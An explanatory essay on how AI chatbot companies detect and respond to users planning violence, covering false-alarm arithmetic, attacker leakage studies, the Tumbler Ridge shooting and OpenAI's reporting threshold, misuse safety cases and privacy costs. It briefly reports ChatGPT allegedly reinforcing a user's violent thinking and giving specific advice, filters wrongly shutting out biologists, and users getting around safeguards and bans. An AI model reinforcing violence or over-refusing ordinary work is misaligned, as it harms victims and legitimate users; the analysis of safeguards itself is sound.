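Before a flag, the odds that a given user is dangerous are one to a million. The software flags 99% of dangerous users and 0.1% of harmless ones, so dangerous users are 990 times as likely to be flagged. That raises the odds to about one to 1,010 after a flag. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is easy to confuse with the 99% chance that the software flags a dangerous person.

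Now suppose staff review every flag and keep 95% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 940 dangerous people among roughly 10,900, or one in twelve. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The software and a hurried reviewer might both mistake a crime novelist's notes for a real plan. If reviewers kept 10% of the harmless users, the 940 would be among about 101,000 people.

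The figure of 1,000 dangerous users is also an assumption. The rates from terrorism and mass shootings suggest 85 to 280 known plots a year among a billion users, and two or three serious attempts at catastrophic harm. The table applies the same software and review to smaller numbers.

| Dangerous users in a billion | Dangerous users left after review | Harmless users left after review | Chance that a remaining user is dangerous |
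|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 200 | 188 | 10,000 | 1 in 54 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,500 |

### Do false alarms make monitoring useless?

Critics of counter-terrorism software have used this arithmetic for years. Schneier on Security's *Data Mining for Terrorists* describes a hypothetical system that scans a trillion emails, phone calls, purchases and other events a year, ten of which belong to real plots. If the system wrongly flags one event in a hundred, it raises a billion false alarms for every real plot, and police must check 27 million leads each day.

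Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the literature on such programs and concluded that they don't work. The ratio in the title is hypothetical. It assumes that a system wrongly flags 1% of people and that one person in ten million is a terrorist. Munk also objects that false alarms use up resources, that the predictions are statistically poor, and that the method reinforces its own errors. For example, if police investigate only people the software flags, they will find offenders only among those people, so the software will seem accurate. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, likewise think that bulk data and machine learning are unlikely to pinpoint terrorists in time to prevent attacks.

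These critics are right about systems meant to infer intent from indirect traces such as phone calls and purchases. A chatbot company has better evidence, because some users describe their plans in their own words. Few harmless people write out a plan to attack a particular school next week, so such a message is much stronger evidence of danger than a suspicious purchase.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on what happens next. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

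p × b > (1 − p) × h,

where p is the chance that the user is dangerous, b is the average benefit of acting against a dangerous user, and h is the harm of acting against a harmless one. Suppose that a refused answer costs a harmless user $1 in wasted time, while a mistaken police visit costs $10,000. Preventing an attack is worth $10 million, but a refusal prevents only one attack in a hundred and a police visit prevents half. A refusal is then worthwhile if more than one flagged user in 100,000 is dangerous, and a police visit if more than one in 500 is. In the first example, the company should therefore refuse to answer as soon as the software flags somebody, but call the police only after the review.

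The dollar figures are invented, but a mistaken arrest does do more harm than a mistaken refusal. Munk's ratio of 100,000 to one would be intolerable for arrests and roughly acceptable for refusals. Some refusals do more harm than others, though, as when Fable's filters shut out biologists.

### How much do attackers reveal?

No detector can find people who reveal nothing, so a 99% detection rate is possible only if almost every dangerous user writes something incriminating. Research on leakage, in which attackers reveal their intent to others before the attack, gives a rough idea of how many might. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 American attackers. The other figures in the table are from earlier studies that Lankford and colleagues summarise.

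| Attackers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | Disclosing specific plans for a mass shooting | about 21% |
| The same attackers | Any disclosure of intent to do harm | nearly half |
| Active shooters, 2000–2013 | Openly expressing violent thoughts or intent | 56% |
| Public mass murderers, 1990–2014 | Some form of leakage | 58% |
| School shooters, in a Secret Service study from 2002 | At least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning an attack | 81% |

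The shares differ mainly because the studies count different things. A specific plan is much rarer than a violent remark. The setting matters too, because pupils spend all day with classmates who may hear about a planned attack. Figures are higher still when studies count any worrying behaviour, which need not include a statement of intent. Courthouse News reports that in most of the public attacks the Secret Service studied, the attacker's behaviour had worried other people. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) describes 175 attackers with identifiable warning signs, so its sample can't be used to estimate how many attackers give none.

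If only 21% of the 1,000 dangerous users revealed a specific plan, the software and the reviewers would find about 200 of them instead of 940. A company could catch more by looking for vaguer signs, but harmless people show those signs too. Suppose one harmless user in 10,000 writes something that looks like a specific plan, while 3% express violent thoughts. Searching for plans would flag about 100,000 people, including 210 of the dangerous users, while searching for violent thoughts would flag 30 million, including 560 of the dangerous users.

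Some attackers are much easier to notice than others. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) analysed 319 people who carried out non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States. Those who sought fame were about three times as likely as the others to make a threat, announce the attack or use social media to publicise it, and those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely. Hagy had to fill gaps in the data with the most common value, and the study's measure of these warnings includes livestreams of the attack itself, which come too late to prevent it. Still, it makes sense that people who want an audience reveal their plans. By contrast, the man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 avoided stating his intent online until one minute before he acted, according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*.

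All these studies concern disclosure to other people or to the public, and nobody has published the share of attackers who confide in a chatbot. That share could be higher than the share who tell other people, because a chatbot feels private and is always available, or lower, because an attacker who wants attention gets little from a private chat. If attackers do confide in chatbots, the companies have some advantages over friends and relatives. Stateline's *Most mass shooters show warning signs before attacks, study finds* reports that warning signs are usually scattered among family, colleagues and institutions, but a company may have months of one person's messages in one place. Its staff also have no personal ties to the user that might discourage them from reporting. In an FBI study described by Mother Jones, worried bystanders told the police in only 41% of cases.

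### Long plots and repeated signs

A company has more chances to detect a plot that takes longer. If it has a 20% chance of detecting a plotter in any month, it will find 20% of those who plan for one month and 93% of those who plan for a year (1 − 0.8¹²). Monitoring should therefore work better against someone trying to make a biological weapon than against a pupil who decides to attack a school next week. But the 93% figure assumes that each month brings an independent 20% chance of detection, and a plotter who never mentions the plan is as hard to detect in the twelfth month as in the first.

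False alarms also accumulate over time. If the software wrongly flags a random 0.1% of users each week, it will flag about 5% of them over a year, or 50 million people. A company can avoid this by reviewing only users who are flagged repeatedly, such as in at least three weeks out of ten. Suppose the software has a 50% chance of flagging a dangerous user each week. About 945 of the 1,000 dangerous users would then reach that threshold, along with only about 120 of the billion harmless ones.

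That result is too optimistic, because false alarms are not random. Crime novelists, historians of terrorism and people with intrusive violent thoughts write about killing week after week. If there are 100,000 such users and the software also flags them half the time, 94,500 of them will reach the threshold, and only one in a hundred people on the list will be dangerous. Requiring repeated flags removes accidental ones, but reviewers still have to distinguish a lasting interest in violence from a plan.

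### Tumbler Ridge

In the best-documented case, OpenAI noticed the future attacker. In June 2025 its software flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for referring a user to the police.

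On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to her former school and killed five pupils and an educational assistant before shooting herself. The attack injured another 27 people. After her name became public, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

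Two weeks after the attack, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would impose changes if the company did not make them very quickly, according to Carrier Management (2026). O'Leary replied that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago" and would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Global News asked when the new criteria had taken effect but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI relaxed its threshold before the attack, checking old bans against the new rule might have led to a referral in time.

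Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April and 30 more in September, according to a column by Jeong (2026), a lawyer, for the South Korean news site iNews24. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. The province wants compensation for its costs and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

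OpenAI admits that it banned the account and did not call the police, and Altman apologised for this in April. The province alleges that safety staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders rejected the advice, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT was defective because it accepted and reinforced violent thinking. A Mother Jones investigation found that the attacker had discussed mass violence with the chatbot for months, according to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026).

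No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable. The company has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' lawsuits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026) and argues that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Jeong points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings.

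The software and the first review both worked, so better detection would not have helped. The failure came at the last step, when OpenAI had to decide whether a user dangerous enough to ban was also dangerous enough to report. Outsiders can't judge from one case whether the threshold was unreasonable, because they don't know how many people OpenAI banned for similar messages and how many of those were harmless. But requiring a threat to be imminent rules out reporting a plan that is still months away, and the main advantage of monitoring is that it can reveal such plans early. Banning the user also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor that account, and it did not recognise her when she returned.

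### How OpenAI decides now

OpenAI published its procedure in April 2026 in *Our commitment to community safety*. Software looks for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, including any pattern over time, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Most cases that break the rules end with a ban, which may extend to the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against fixed criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the hard ones. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

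OpenAI's wording still requires a threat to be imminent, but users no longer have to mention a target, a method and a date before the company will act. This change should catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it will also catch more harmless people. OpenAI has not published its criteria in enough detail for anyone to estimate how many of each. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC objects that OpenAI's promises are voluntary and argues for enforceable legal duties.

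Later changes mostly added responses milder than a call to the police. In July, OpenAI announced that it would tell parents with linked accounts when a teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In October, it announced the feature that ends chats fixated on violence and said ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons from users it believes are under 18, even if they show no violent intent. These measures suit uncertain cases because a mistake does little harm, and restricting information for all teenagers doesn't require the company to identify the dangerous ones.

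### From effort to expected harm

Monitoring can reduce harm without identifying anybody to the police, if refusals and bans make a project so laborious that people give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this effect. A hypothetical developer pays testers to try to get harmful help despite the safeguards and records how much effort they need. It then enters this figure into a model that includes how many people attempt an attack each year, how much effort they are willing to make, how their chance of success rises with effort, and how much harm a successful attack would do. The model estimates the expected harm, which the developer can compare with the level it considers acceptable.

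Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people a year each spend at least a month on a project that would take three months with unrestricted help from an AI system. Each person who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people on average. The table assumes that persistence follows Righetti's curve, in which the share still working after t months is 1/t.

| Extra work caused by the safeguards | People who finish each year | Expected deaths a year |
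|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 333 |
| One week | 3.1 | 310 |
| Nine months | 0.8 | 83 |

Safeguards that delay an attacker by a week therefore achieve little, even if they block every direct request. The estimate can also change suddenly, because one person who finds a way around the safeguards can tell everyone else. If that removed the nine-month obstacle for half a year, expected deaths for that year would rise from 83 to about 208. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the estimate after release and to respond quickly when it rises. A quick response is especially useful against long projects, because someone who needs help for three months gains little from a gap that the developer closes in a week.

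The method links safety tests to the harm people care about, which a refusal rate alone does not do. Its weakest inputs are again the number of people who would try and how long they would persist. Testers may also be more skilled than a typical attacker, or less determined.

### Deterrence and displacement

Dangerous users who know about monitoring may give up, stay but say less, or go elsewhere. The company can't easily tell which has happened, because the alarming messages stop in each case. Even attackers who expect to die may fear that the police will stop them first, although that fear hindered Aum Shinrikyo without deterring it.

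Dangerous people can easily avoid one company's monitoring if another chatbot or an open-weight model is nearly as useful. Suppose that 100 of them use a monitored service, 30 leave for an unmonitored tool that is 80% as helpful, and the company catches half of those who stay. The total help they get falls by 41%, from 100 to 59 (30 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.5). If 70 leave and the other tool is just as good, it falls by only 15%. The people who leave are also likely to be the more careful ones, who were harder to catch and are probably more capable. Monitoring by one company therefore protects best against impulsive people, and against tasks for which the alternatives are clearly worse.

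### Privacy and the burden on the police

Monitoring affects everybody who uses the service, including people who turn to a chatbot because they are afraid to talk to anyone else. *The Tyee (2026)*, a Canadian news magazine, argues that the most vulnerable users may stop disclosing their thoughts if doing so can lead to a police visit, and says that nobody has studied this effect. The concern is plausible because Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was associated with suicidality and past counselling, and they interpret it as a possible cry for help. If fear of the police halved disclosure, monitoring would find half as many dangerous users, and many suicidal people who were no threat to others would lose a chance to get help.

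Monitoring also faces objections of principle. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Jeong writes that a company in South Korea may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a privacy claim if it does. Jeong also warns that courts may hold a company that looks for danger to a higher standard than one that never looks, which would give companies a reason not to look.

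The workload could be manageable. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the million flags in the first example, about 90 full-time staff could do the work. If the police then spend 20 hours on each of the 10,900 remaining cases, they need about 120 officers worldwide. Without the review, they would need about 11,000 officers to investigate all million flags. But the cases would be spread unevenly, and a small force that receives several false reports may take the next one less seriously. OpenAI makes roughly 800 referrals a year, far fewer than 10,900, probably because its threshold is stricter than the one in the example or its software catches less.

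A police investigation doesn't always settle whether an alarm was false. In the Brazilian case that OpenAI publicised, the company alerted the FBI, which passed the report to Brazil. Police arrested the farmer on 19 June, three days after the information reached the state force. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a version of a BBC report, says that they hurried because his messages suggested he meant to kill his son by 20 June. Police also believe he discussed attacks on schools and churches. At his home they found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and the officer in charge said that everything OpenAI had reported proved true. His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot, and prosecutors had not charged him when he was released. The published evidence doesn't show whether the referral saved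 a child's life or put a suicidal man in jail for what he typed.
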